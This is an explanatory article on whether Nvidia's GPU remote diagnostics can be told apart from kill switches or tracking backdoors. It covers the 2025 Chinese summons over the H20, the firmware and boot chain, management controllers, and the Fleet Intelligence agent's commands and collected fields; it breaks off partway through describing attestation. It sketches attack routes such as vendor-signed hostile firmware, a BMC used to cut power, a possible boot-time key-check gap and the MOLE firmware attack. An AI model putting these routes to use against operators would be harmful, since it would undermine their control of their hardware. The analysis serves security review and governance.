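# Can remote diagnostics in GPUs be told apart from kill switches and tracking backdoors?

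## What is the dispute about, and what would count as a backdoor or a kill switch?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but data centres now use thousands of them to train and run AI models. The leading designer is the American company Nvidia. GPUs run hot and break down, and one faulty chip can hold up a job that spans hundreds of others, so operators want early warning of faults. Makers offer monitoring services to provide it. A small program on the customer's server gathers readings such as temperatures, error counts and software versions, and sends them over the internet to the maker, whose software checks them for signs of trouble.

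That arrangement connects a customer's machine to the chip's maker, which may be based in a rival country. Customers and governments have asked whether the maker could use the same connection to locate a chip or switch it off.

### The summons

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a data-centre GPU designed to stay within American export limits. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had lifted a block on H20 sales to China that it had imposed in April (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

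In its brief public statement, quoted here from the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator referred to "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and hand over supporting materials.

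The strength of the accusation depends partly on the translation. *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, from the German technology site heise, agrees with Geopolitechs that the technology was "mature". A company can have a mature technology without having put it into a particular product. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a stronger version, in which the experts reveal that the chips "have location tracking". On the more common reading, the regulator implied that the H20 could be tracked or shut down and asked Nvidia to show otherwise, but never flatly asserted it.

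The regulator also published nothing that an outsider could check. It named none of the experts and described no test. At the time, heise knew of no confirmation that such technology existed. A reader commenting on Schneier's post reasonably asked why the regulator had relied on AI experts, when finding a hidden function in a chip is work for security researchers. None of this disproves the charge, since a state that had found a hidden function might keep the details secret.

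The reference to Washington, at least, was accurate. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had designed chips as a physicist, had told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips, to check that they were where their export licences allowed, and to prevent unlicensed ones from booting up. The Chip Security Act, which he then co-sponsored in May 2025, was milder on the second point, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds no mandatory kill switch in the draft. Chinese officials had therefore seen an American lawmaker ask for both functions. This is weak evidence that the H20 had either one, and if anything it suggests the opposite, because lawmakers seldom need to demand a feature that already exists. But the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Geopolitechs quotes, called for work on "new and existing location verification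 features", so somebody in the US government thought that some existed.

Foster has since offered some evidence for the "mature" part of the charge. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relayed his account that Nvidia's representatives responded to his tracking requirements in private technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the story. If Foster remembers correctly, Nvidia was able to build location checks. His account does not show whether any were in the H20 in 2025, and it has no bearing on remote shutdown.

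A summons is normally not a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs explains. A formal cybersecurity review would have been more serious. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. Informal pressure on the H20 began before any such review. The day after the summons, the state-run *People's Daily* argued in a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" that only "convincing security evidence" from the company could restore trust, according to GIXtools' *China demands 'security evidence' from Nvidia over H20 chip backdoor fears*. This left Nvidia to prove that the chip had no backdoor. By 12 August, unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) had described official notices discouraging firms from using the H20,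 especially for government and national-security work.

### Where Nvidia drew the line

On the day of the summons, Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It gave a fuller reply on 5 August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Sun (2025) attributes to David Reber, the company's chief security officer. In it, Reber denied that Nvidia's GPUs had kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should.

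Reber argues that a control that can disable a chip is a single point of failure, because anyone who learns to operate it, including a criminal or a hostile army, gains the same power as the maker. His precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993, with a built-in way for the government to read the traffic. Researchers found flaws in it that opened the system to tampering, and users lost confidence in it simply because the government had access. This is a good argument against building such a mechanism, but it is much weaker as evidence that Nvidia has not built one, and Reber included no design documents or test results that a sceptic could examine. In public, both sides had only asserted their positions.

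Some advocates of a GPU kill switch had pointed to the features that let people find a lost phone or wipe it remotely. In the post, Reber rejected the comparison because those are optional software features under the user's control. He put Nvidia's own diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching in the same category because they run "with the user's knowledge and consent". He wrote that a hardwired kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and compared it to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case it decided that the buyer should not be driving.

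Reber's distinction combines two questions: who consents, and whether the mechanism is in software or in the silicon. Reber's examples vary both at once, since the phone owner consents to a software feature while the car buyer gets a hardware one without consenting. This leaves out the mixed cases. A customer might have to install monitoring software as a condition of buying the chip, and so have little choice even though the mechanism is in software. Or a chip might contain a hardware lock, used with the owner's full consent, that makes the chip useless to a thief because only the owner holds the key.

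For the person whose GPU is disabled, consent matters more than whether the mechanism is in hardware or software, because the GPU stops working either way. The location still matters because a circuit in a finished chip is permanent, while an owner can in principle delete a program. Firmware, the software that runs on a device's own small processors below the operating system, falls between the two.

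One of the mixed cases has since become company policy. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out GPU computing) to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA says this will let customers verify the identity and location of their chips when the US export-control agency audits them. Fleet Intelligence is software and NVIDIA has been open about the requirement, which satisfies one half of Reber's 2025 test. It fits the other half less well because it is no longer optional for those customers.

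### Five terms

People on every side of this dispute use the same terms loosely. A modern car, which also sends data to its maker, offers a clear example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example with a car |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Measurements that a device sends out automatically | The car sends its mileage and engine temperature to the maker every night |
| Remote diagnostics | Finding faults from a distance by reading a machine's state, without changing it | A technician at the maker reads the data and warns the driver that the battery is failing |
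| Remote control | Any ability of an outside party to change what a machine does | The maker unlocks the doors for a driver who has left the keys inside |
| Backdoor | Access to a system that its owner does not know about or cannot refuse | The maker keeps a master key to every car and tells no buyer |
| Kill switch | A mechanism by which someone other than the operator can disable a device or cut its performance | The dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake |

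These categories overlap. A kill switch can be disclosed. For example, a car finance contract can say that the lender will immobilise the car if the driver stops paying. Hidden telemetry counts as a backdoor even if it controls nothing, and a "tracking backdoor" is telemetry about a chip's location that the owner does not know about or cannot stop. Cutting performance belongs under "kill switch" because a GPU slowed to a tenth of its speed is useless for training a large model, even though it still runs.

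The words "or cannot refuse" make this meaning of "backdoor" wider than the everyday one, which implies secrecy. A fair objection is that it also covers ordinary regulation, such as the devices that lorry drivers in many countries must carry to record their hours, which few people would call backdoors. The wider meaning is useful in practice because an owner who knows about an access route but cannot close it is still exposed to whatever its holder decides to do, as is an owner who doesn't know about it. Disclosure is still valuable because it lets buyers choose another product, but it is a separate safeguard from the ability to refuse access.

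The Chinese regulator's demand also covers vulnerabilities, which are unintended flaws. An attacker who finds one may get the same access that a deliberate backdoor would give. The two differ in the designer's intention, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the chip.

### Four questions to ask of a channel

The same difficulty affects diagnostic channels. Suppose a server sends its maker an hourly message containing a GPU's serial number, temperature and error count. An engineer uses the message to spot a failing fan. An export official with a copy could compare the serial number with the internet address the message came from, and ask why a chip licensed for one country appears to be in another. Neither the message nor the program that sent it shows whether it was meant for the engineer or the official.

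Nvidia's stated purpose for Fleet Intelligence has changed over time. The company announced the tool in December 2025 as a way to monitor chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America, it confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Nvidia was promoting it for viewing a global fleet, monitoring its health and checking the chips' integrity cryptographically. By 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive was telling a Senate committee that the company had developed and deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The change need not be deceitful, because one tool can serve all these purposes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which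 campaigns for chip tracking, makes the same point when it argues that GPUs already send out so much telemetry that adding a location check would take "minimal technical change", which would also worry a suspicious customer.

Asking what a channel is for therefore gets an outsider only as far as the maker's word. Four other questions can be put to the machine itself, and to the contracts and cryptographic keys around it:

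1. What can leave the machine? This covers which readings go out, how often and to whom. Someone who records the network traffic can answer part of it, though encryption may hide the contents.
2. What can enter the machine and change its behaviour? Commands, new settings and software updates all count. A program that accepts none of them gives an outsider far less to work with than one that does.
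3. Who can alter the mechanism later? A program that only reads temperatures today can do something else tomorrow if the maker can replace it without asking.
4. Can the operator refuse the channel or end it, and what stops working then? The operator is whoever runs the servers, who may be neither their owner nor the tenant renting them, so one party's consent does not settle the matter for the others. Part of the answer comes from cutting the connection and watching whether the GPUs carry on.

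The answers are only partly observable, because a function that lies dormant until it receives a particular signal will do nothing during a week of testing. An auditor who detects a chip sending its location has proof that it does so, but finding no transmission shows only that none was detected under the test conditions.

The questions measure how much a customer has to take on trust. Any phone that installs its own updates does badly on the third, because its owner depends on the maker's future good behaviour. Most owners knowingly accept this, and hardly anyone considers such a phone compromised, so a maker might also complain that the questions are too broad. But a bad result does not establish guilt, and a court or foreign ministry that cares about motive will still want emails and sworn testimony.

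In the summer of 2025, the argument was almost entirely about the first two questions. The Chinese regulator alleged that the chips could send out their location and receive a shutdown order, and Nvidia denied any remote way to "access or control" them. The third question hardly came up, although Reber had listed "timely patching" among the harmless services that Nvidia provides. Patching is the only service on his list whose purpose is to change the software a customer's machine runs.

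## What can a GPU's firmware see, change and send?

Patching a GPU server replaces programs on the GPU as well as on the server around it. A typical Nvidia chip contains between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, alongside the thousands of arithmetic units that do the customer's calculations, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). These processors run Nvidia's firmware, not customers' programs. The firmware starts the chip, protects its memory, sets its speed and shares out its resources. It would be the most convenient place to hide a tracker or a kill switch, because a maker can add one after the chip has left the factory.

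### The processors inside the chip

The details change with each generation of chip. Hopper, the generation of the H100 and the H20, and its successor Blackwell have four processors that bear on this dispute:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the chip's root of trust, the part that checks later firmware using code and keys fixed at manufacture. It starts as soon as the GPU has power.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip while it works. It allocates memory and other resources, and turns requests from the server into settings of individual hardware controls.
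- The secure processor (SEC2) decrypts incoming data, wipes memory after use and probably signs the reports that prove a chip's identity and firmware version (attestation).
- The power management unit (PMU) regulates power and clock speed.

The GSP does work that used to run on the server. An operating system controls a device through a program called a driver, and Nvidia's driver once did most of the work of managing the GPU. threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) described a 34-megabyte file in Nvidia's driver package that contained a program for the new processor, large enough to take over a significant part of the driver's job. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP can improve performance because it reaches the GPU's internals faster than the server's CPU can. The firmware is on by default in every generation since Turing (2018).

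This has made the driver's work harder to inspect. An administrator can pause or trace a program on the server's CPU, but has no comparable access to the GSP. NVIDIA documents a driver setting that disables the GSP firmware, but on Hopper and Blackwell the FSP has already finished starting up by the time the driver loads.

According to RISC-V International's summary of a talk by an Nvidia vice-president, the GSP "has full access to everything in the GPU". That includes the memory holding a customer's AI model and data. Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts the model and data on their way to the chip, so that the cloud provider running the server cannot read them. But the GPU has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and the mode treats Nvidia's firmware as trusted. The mode therefore protects a customer from a cloud provider much better than it protects either of them from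 Nvidia.

Even with full rights on the server, an administrator does not have full control of the GPU. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a Linux kernel document on Nvidia's older controllers, describes a "heavy secure" level of firmware that can access almost everything on the GPU. Some tasks, such as setting up a protected region of GPU memory, require firmware at that level, and the server's CPU cannot perform them.

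### Which code can outsiders read?

Nvidia has published its attestation tools and the source code for the part of its driver that runs in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. But it provides the GSP's program only as a compiled file. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that Nvidia released such files for three generations of its RTX cards so that Nouveau, an independent open-source driver, could use them.

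Anyone can download these files and translate them back into processor instructions. But the 2021 file had no function names left, and even specialists take a long time to work out what tens of megabytes of unlabelled instructions do. NVIDIA also added encrypted firmware over the Turing and Ampere generations, which outsiders cannot read without the key.

Skilled researchers can still learn a good deal about the firmware from outside. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the H100's confidential computing system by adding recording code to the open driver. They intercepted the driver's exchanges with the GSP and decoded 1,588 types of command, using definitions from Nvidia's developer kit. An operator could use the same method to log the commands the driver sends to the GSP.

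Gu and colleagues could not see how the processors work internally. They could not determine whether the FSP or SEC2 produces the attestation report, because Nvidia names the FSP in a talk but SEC2 in its patents. They also read all 4.2 million positions in the memory window through which a server controls an H100, and 1,042 still returned a nonzero value with confidential computing on. Nvidia has not published a full description of its control registers, so the researchers called on the company to explain what the exposed registers do.

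The study provides little evidence for or against backdoors. It tested whether a cloud provider could spy on or interfere with a tenant, and did not consider the threat of a dishonest chip maker.

### How the chip starts

Secure start-up relies on digital signatures. Nvidia runs a firmware file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Only the holder of the private key can make the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

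Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and Gu and colleagues together give the sequence for a Hopper GPU:

1. At the factory, Nvidia fixes the first program in read-only memory, called the boot ROM. It also burns a secret identity key, different for every chip, into fuses, which are tiny links that can change state only once.
2. When the power comes on, the boot ROM checks the FSP's own firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip made by Microchip checks it as well.
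3. The driver starts on the server and waits for the FSP to finish. It then takes two more programs from its own package of files: a small loader and the GSP's main program.
4. The driver sends the FSP a message containing the loader's location in memory, its hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies the loader, checks the signature and starts the loader only if the check succeeds.
5. The loader copies the GSP's main program into GPU memory, checks it in turn and starts the GSP. From then on, the driver manages the chip by sending commands to the GSP.

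Step 4 appears to have a weakness, because the public key arrives in the same message as the code. An attacker could create a new pair of keys, sign a hostile loader and send the matching public key with it. Unless the FSP also compares the public key with a reference fixed in the chip, the signature shows only that somebody signed the loader. The Linux documentation does not describe this comparison, but other secure-boot designs commonly store a hash of the maker's key for this purpose.

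The type of signature varies between chips, but this doesn't change what the holder of the private key can do. The same documentation lists RSA signatures, which are 384 bytes long at the key size Nvidia uses. In a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Tabi (2026) gave that length for Hopper but 96 bytes for a Blackwell data-centre chip, which fits a newer method based on elliptic curves.

Ampere, the generation before Hopper, used a longer startup chain. The Linux kernel documentation pages *VBIOS* and *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describe signed programs, stored in a memory chip on the card, that start the PMU and other controllers before the driver loads. So on both Ampere and Hopper, some of Nvidia's firmware is already running when the operating system first contacts the GPU.

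Signatures alone cannot keep out old firmware, because a release from two years ago still has a valid signature. An attacker could reinstall it to bring back a flaw that Nvidia has since fixed. Nvidia's documentation for its automotive chips describes a defense called ratcheting. At start-up, the chip compares the firmware's version with a minimum version stored in fuses, and stops if the firmware is older. Fuses cannot be changed back, so the minimum can only rise.

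NVIDIA's other GPUs appear to use a similar method. In driver code that Radix Linux hosts, each firmware program's identifier leads to a fuse register, which the driver uses to find a valid signature. For data-centre systems, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that customers using its confidential computing features cannot return from version 1.8.0 of the Hopper firmware to version 1.7.1 or earlier. Some downgrades are possible, since NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter on forcing them.

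Protection against downgrades also limits which firmware an operator can run. A customer that spent months examining one release might be unable to return to it after coming to distrust the next.

### Who can make the chip run new code?

Nvidia has to sign any new firmware for a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, so operators cannot write their own. Someone with administrator access to the server or its management controller then has to load it.

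In practice, operators have limited control over the GSP's firmware because it comes inside the driver package and has the same version number as the driver. An operator can't get a security fix in a new driver without also installing new GPU firmware, and has no practical way to check what that firmware does.

According to Linux kernel documentation, software can use the FSP to change a set of stored settings, or "knobs", without a firmware update. They cover error correction, confidential computing, the sharing of one GPU among several virtual machines, and NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Each knob has one value for the current session and another that takes effect at the next start. An inspection of the firmware alone could miss important differences, because two GPUs with identical signed firmware can behave differently if their settings differ. For example, a bad NVLink setting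 could leave a GPU working but nearly useless for a training job that spans many chips.

By contrast, the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, loads the firmware for the GPU's controller from an ordinary system folder without checking any signature (Hasan, 2025, *FAARM*). In an attack called MOLE, an intruder who already controls the operating system's kernel replaces this firmware with a hostile version, which can copy data out of protected GPU memory at more than 40 megabytes a second. It can also alter an AI model's answers while the device appears to work normally.

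In Hasan's proposed defence, the phone's most privileged software checks the vendor's signature and then locks the firmware so that nothing can overwrite it. In tests using software emulation, the defence blocked tampered files and added about 1.3 milliseconds to the loading time. These tests show that the logic works, but not how it would perform on a real phone.

The study's abstract extends the danger to "cloud accelerators", but its evidence concerns Mali. Hasan states that GPU controllers typically load firmware without integrity checks, which is wrong for Hopper and Blackwell, where an unsigned loader would fail at step 4. Hostile firmware, if it did run, could still do similar damage on Nvidia's chips. A controller with privileged access to memory can bypass the protections that depend on it, and Nvidia's GSP has at least as much access to its own chip.

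Signatures keep intruders out of that position but leave the vendor in it. The owner of an unprotected Mali GPU could in principle replace the vendor's firmware with a version the owner had inspected. Hasan's defence would prevent this, because only the vendor could sign firmware. Most customers would probably accept that trade-off, since they have more reason to fear criminals than the vendor, but a government that regards the vendor's home country as an adversary might not.

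### What firmware reads, and how it can stop a GPU

Operators need detailed readings to manage a GPU. Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, shows them a chip's temperature, power draw, clock speeds, memory errors, load and serial number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which surveys ways to monitor AI hardware, notes that the H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips.

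Such readings can reveal what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processors were. Nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the work, and Ansari found no systematic test against deliberate evasion. The 95% figure may still be the relevant one for customers who send GPU health data to a maker in good faith, since they aren't disguising their work either.

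The firmware that takes these readings must also be able to slow or stop the chip. A GPU that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, and if the temperature keeps rising, it shuts down to prevent damage. Firmware also keeps the chip within its power limit and resets parts of it after a fault. If the signature check at start-up fails, the GSP's program does not run and the GPU is unusable.

An inspector would therefore find code that can disable the GPU in any modern data-centre chip, including one with no kill switch. To identify a kill switch, the inspector would have to find out what triggers that code and whether anyone other than the operator can trigger it.

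Firmware bugs show that this code can stop a GPU from working. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a fault that made Blackwell GPUs hang after running continuously for more than 60 days. According to NVIDIA, an earlier firmware release for Hopper GPUs could make a GPU lose its internal connection to the server during start-up in one security mode.

Nvidia disclosed both faults, and there is no reason to think either was deliberate. But the Blackwell fault required only the passage of time, with no message from outside. A deliberate shutdown timer could produce the same symptom. A month-long test would miss such a timer, and blocking every network connection would not stop it.

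### How data gets out and commands get in

A GPU normally has no internet connection of its own. It plugs into PCIe, the internal connections between a server's components. Everything it sends or receives has to pass through another part of the machine, mainly the network cards, the management controller or the driver.

#### Network cards

Network cards use the same internal connections as the GPU. Nvidia's DGX B200 server, which has eight Blackwell GPUs, includes ConnectX-7 cards for cluster and storage traffic and a BlueField-3 card, according to the parts list in Nvidia's *Version 25.02.5*. Nvidia also makes these cards, and each has its own firmware. Its GPUDirect technology lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, because going through the CPU would slow down training.

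A BlueField card is a data-processing unit with its own processors, and it can run its own operating system. It can send traffic that the server's operating system never handles, so a firewall on the server would not catch it. GPU firmware could not send a message this way alone, because the card needs a working connection and instructions to use it. But if Nvidia had signed hostile firmware for both the GPU and the card, the two could work together to send data without the server's operating system detecting it.

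Devices in a server can read and write its main memory without involving the CPU, and Linux kernel documentation confirms that the small controllers inside Nvidia's GPUs can do this too. If nothing restricted this access, hostile GPU firmware could search the server's memory for passwords or alter the operating system. A unit called the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) gives the operator some protection. It checks each request against a table that the operating system maintains, and blocks access to any memory that the table does not allow.

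With suitable settings, the server can also route traffic between a GPU and a network card through this check. This slows the traffic, so operators of training clusters often leave the direct path open.

The IOMMU also does not check the contents of memory that the GPU is allowed to use, and the GPU needs some shared memory to work. The driver requests the entries in the IOMMU's table, so the IOMMU offers little protection against a hostile driver. *GPUBreach* (2026) investigates whether a customer's program on the GPU can take over the chip's memory and then the server's kernel. It uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to them.

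Filtering outside the server is more dependable. Cluster and storage cards don't need to reach the internet, so the operator can connect them to a network with no route to it. A separate firewall can restrict cards that do need outside access to approved destinations. Neither measure requires the operator to trust anything inside the server, although it helps if the firewall comes from a different supplier.

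#### The management controller

Most data-centre servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own network connection and keeps working when the main operating system has crashed. Staff use it to read sensors, restart machines and install firmware remotely. This is called out-of-band management because it does not go through the system it manages.

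The BMC has its own connection to the GPU. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of Nvidia slides, shows it as a slow control link to the FSP, with limited access to functions such as resetting the GPU. The BMC can also deliver new firmware, and Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* explains how to send it over the network through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. New firmware for the GPU tray takes effect only after the whole system has powered down and restarted.

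Other manufacturers' servers work similarly. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page describes using Dell's own controller to update the firmware on an H100 board. The update can fail if the server is off, because the controller's inventory does not list the GPU board at that point.

Anyone who controls the BMC can turn the server off without any hidden function in the GPU. Operators do this for ordinary maintenance, but an intruder or a supplier with a secret password could use it as a kill switch for every GPU in the machine. The FSP's signature checks would stop such a person from loading their own GPU firmware, but not from cutting the power.

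Operators can fairly easily close this route to outsiders by putting the management connections on a separate network, blocking that network from the internet and requiring staff to log in through a guarded gateway. The BMC does not need to contact the GPU's maker to do its job, so an unexplained attempt would be a good reason to investigate.

#### The driver and the agent

Gu and colleagues found that, in ordinary use, the GSP exchanges messages only with Nvidia's kernel driver. The firmware sends readings such as temperature and error counts to the driver, which passes them to any program on the server that has permission to request them. Commands to change a clock speed or reset the chip go the other way. A reading can reach Nvidia by this route only if software on the server sends it over the network.

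The driver could send data over the network, since it runs with the highest privileges in the operating system and could bypass a firewall on the same machine. Its kernel part is open source, so an operator can read the code, compile it and install that copy, which leaves less room for a hidden network function. Other parts of the driver package remain closed, including the software through which customers' programs use the GPU, so a firewall outside the server is still worthwhile.

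Nvidia's GPUs can do ordinary computing with no outside connection, although the company's standard attestation process looks up certificates and reference values on its servers. Nvidia cannot send commands in real time to a server that has no internet connection, but a technician can still bring in updates on a disk, and the server can receive new firmware whenever the operator installs a driver.

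The diagnostic service's monitoring program, called an agent, is the easiest software on this route for an operator to control. It runs above the operating system, so the operator can limit its permissions, block its connection or delete it, and the GPU does not need it to calculate.

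## How does a remote diagnostic service work, step by step?

Nvidia's agent, `fleetint`, is the part of Fleet Intelligence that customers run. Nvidia runs the other part, a website and database, on its own servers. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it described optional software that customers would install themselves to spot overheating, power spikes and failing parts across all their GPUs. The company said it would publish the agent's source code and that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". It also repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

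The service became generally available in spring 2026, free of charge, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. NVIDIA plans to use fault data from all its customers to predict failures. This would give it an advantage over a customer monitoring only its own GPUs, because a fault that one operator sees twice a year may occur every day somewhere in the world.

### From installation to removal

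For example, the administrator of a server with eight Blackwell GPUs running Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, types the commands below. The commands for checking, enrolling and unenrolling the server come from NVIDIA's *Usage*, and those for installing and removing the agent come from NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*. `sudo` runs a command with full administrator rights.

1. Install the agent. `sudo apt install ./fleetint_VERSION_amd64.deb` puts the program on the server and starts it as a background service. It also brings in the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which reads the GPUs, and two packages for attestation. The agent can now take readings, but it has no credentials for sending them to Nvidia.
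2. Check the server. `sudo fleetint precheck` looks for a supported GPU, a recent enough driver, DCGM and the attestation tool, and prints the results.
3. Create an enrolment token. The administrator logs in to the Fleet Intelligence website and generates a token, which works like a password with an expiry date. The website displays it only once, according to NVIDIA's *Inventory*.
4. Enrol the server. `sudo fleetint enroll --endpoint=<address> --token-file=<file>` repeats the checks and sends the token to Nvidia over an encrypted connection. In exchange, the agent receives a second credential, a JSON Web Token (JWT), which it uses for all later exports. It stores the JWT in a local database, along with Nvidia's addresses for metrics, logs and attestation challenges.
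5. Let it run. Exporting needs no further command. By default, the agent sends health data every minute, takes an inventory of the machine every hour and runs an attestation check every 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. That makes 1,440 health messages a day from one server.
6. Unenrol the server. `sudo fleetint unenroll` deletes the JWT, any stored copy of the enrolment token and all of Nvidia's addresses. The agent then stops exporting to Nvidia until somebody enrols it again.
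7. Remove the agent. `sudo apt remove fleetint` deletes the program, and `sudo apt purge fleetint` deletes its configuration files as well.

At step 4, the administrator can also attach two labels to the server, and the agent stores them. `--node-group` names a group of similar machines. `--compute-zone` names a group of machines in the same place, such as a data centre or a country. The compute zone is whatever the administrator types, so it does not prove where the server is.

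Unenrolling has no effect on data that NVIDIA already holds. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Customers can also revoke an enrolment token, but NVIDIA does not say there whether this cancels JWTs already obtained with it. An operator who wants to be certain of cutting off a server should unenrol it and also use an outside firewall to block the agent's connection to the host named in NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting*.

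### What the agent collects

DCGM reads temperatures and other values from the GPU's driver through a library called NVML. The agent takes each reading from DCGM, judges whether the component is healthy and makes the result available for export. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes this process, in which sending the data off the server is optional. The agent also keeps its readings in a local database for 24 hours by default.

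NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the fields and gives a reason for each. The main ones fall into these groups:

| Part of the server | Description of the machine, sent once or when it changes | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Model, memory size, serial number, unique ID, board number, position in the server, firmware version | Temperature, power, energy, clock speeds, slowdowns, memory use, memory errors, fault codes, activity of each type of arithmetic unit, traffic to the server and to other GPUs |
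| Host | Name, unique ID, operating system, driver version, time of last start, processor type, memory size, disk models, disk serial numbers, space used | Processor temperature, power use and power limit |
| Network | Public internet address, main private address, name and addresses of each network interface | State of the Ethernet and InfiniBand connections |

Most of this data has an obvious use in maintenance. A rising count of memory errors can indicate that a GPU is about to fail, and a technician can use the serial number to find the one to replace. A full disk can stall a training job, just as a broken GPU can. The public internet address is harder to justify as maintenance data. NVIDIA's stated reasons for collecting it are auditing, tracing outside access and identifying which machines can reach the internet. The address also indicates roughly where the server is.

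The list includes no prompts, model weights or files, but Nvidia can still learn something about the customer's work. The agent reports how busy the GPU's tensor cores (units built for the matrix arithmetic in AI) are with each number format. Nvidia says integer activity helps analyse "quantized inference", which means running a finished model with shortened numbers to save memory. Double-precision activity usually indicates scientific computing. The classifiers that Ansari surveyed separated AI training from other work using less specific signals than these, so Nvidia could probably tell, minute by minute, whether a customer's GPUs were training a model, serving users or idle.

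An operator can turn much of this off. Starting the agent with `--components=all,-accelerator-nvidia-dcgm-prof` removes the component that takes detailed activity readings. Setting `FLEETINT_INCLUDE_MACHINEINFO` to `false` removes the machine description from the health messages, but the hourly inventory has a separate setting, `FLEETINT_INVENTORY_ENABLED`. To withhold serial numbers, an operator would probably have to change both settings. The activity component, the machine description and the inventory are all on by default.

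The defaults can also change from one version to the next. In version 1.3.0, NVIDIA switched off by default the component that monitors which programs are running on the GPU, according to its *Releases*. That reduced what the agent collects, but a later version could increase it, so a customer who approved the list of fields would need to check it again after every update.

### Using the agent without Nvidia's servers

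The agent can also write its readings to files on the server:

`sudo fleetint run --offline-mode --path=/tmp/fleetint --duration=00:05:00 --format=csv`

This command collects data for five minutes and saves it in a format that any spreadsheet can open. It works on a server with no internet connection. NVIDIA recommends that customers write a local sample to verify what the agent collects. This is a sensible first check, but it would not reveal whether the agent writes fewer fields to the file than it sends over the network. To rule that out, somebody has to read the source code, or decrypt the agent's traffic and compare it with the file.

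For continuous monitoring, the agent can supply the same kinds of readings to Prometheus, an open-source monitoring tool that operators run themselves. By default, only an administrator on the same server can reach the agent's local interface. To let Prometheus collect from many servers, the operator has to open a network port. The port uses unencrypted HTTP, so it needs a firewall in front of it.

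An operator can therefore monitor every temperature and error count in a data centre without sending any of them to Nvidia. In doing so, the operator gives up Nvidia's hosted dashboard, its repair advice and whatever Nvidia has learned from faults elsewhere. That may be a small loss for a large cloud company with its own engineers, but it would be a bigger one for a firm with forty servers and no GPU specialist.

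### How attestation works

An intruder with administrator rights on the server could alter the agent so that its readings always show a genuine, healthy GPU. Attestation addresses this by having the GPU sign a statement with a secret key that the server's software cannot read.

NVIDIA describes how the chip signs its measurements and how the company checks them. Together with the challenge number, which works the same way in most attestation systems, the process is as follows:

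1. The agent fetches a random number, called a nonce, from the address that it stored at enrolment.
2. The agent passes the nonce to the GPU and requests its measurements. These are mainly hashes (fingerprints) of its firmware.
3. The GPU joins the nonce *n* to the measurements *m* and signs them with its private key *k*. The signature is *s* = Sign(*k*, *n* + *m*), where the plus sign means "followed by".
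4. The measurements, the signature and the chip's certificates go to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The certificates connect the GPU's public key to a root key that belongs to Nvidia.
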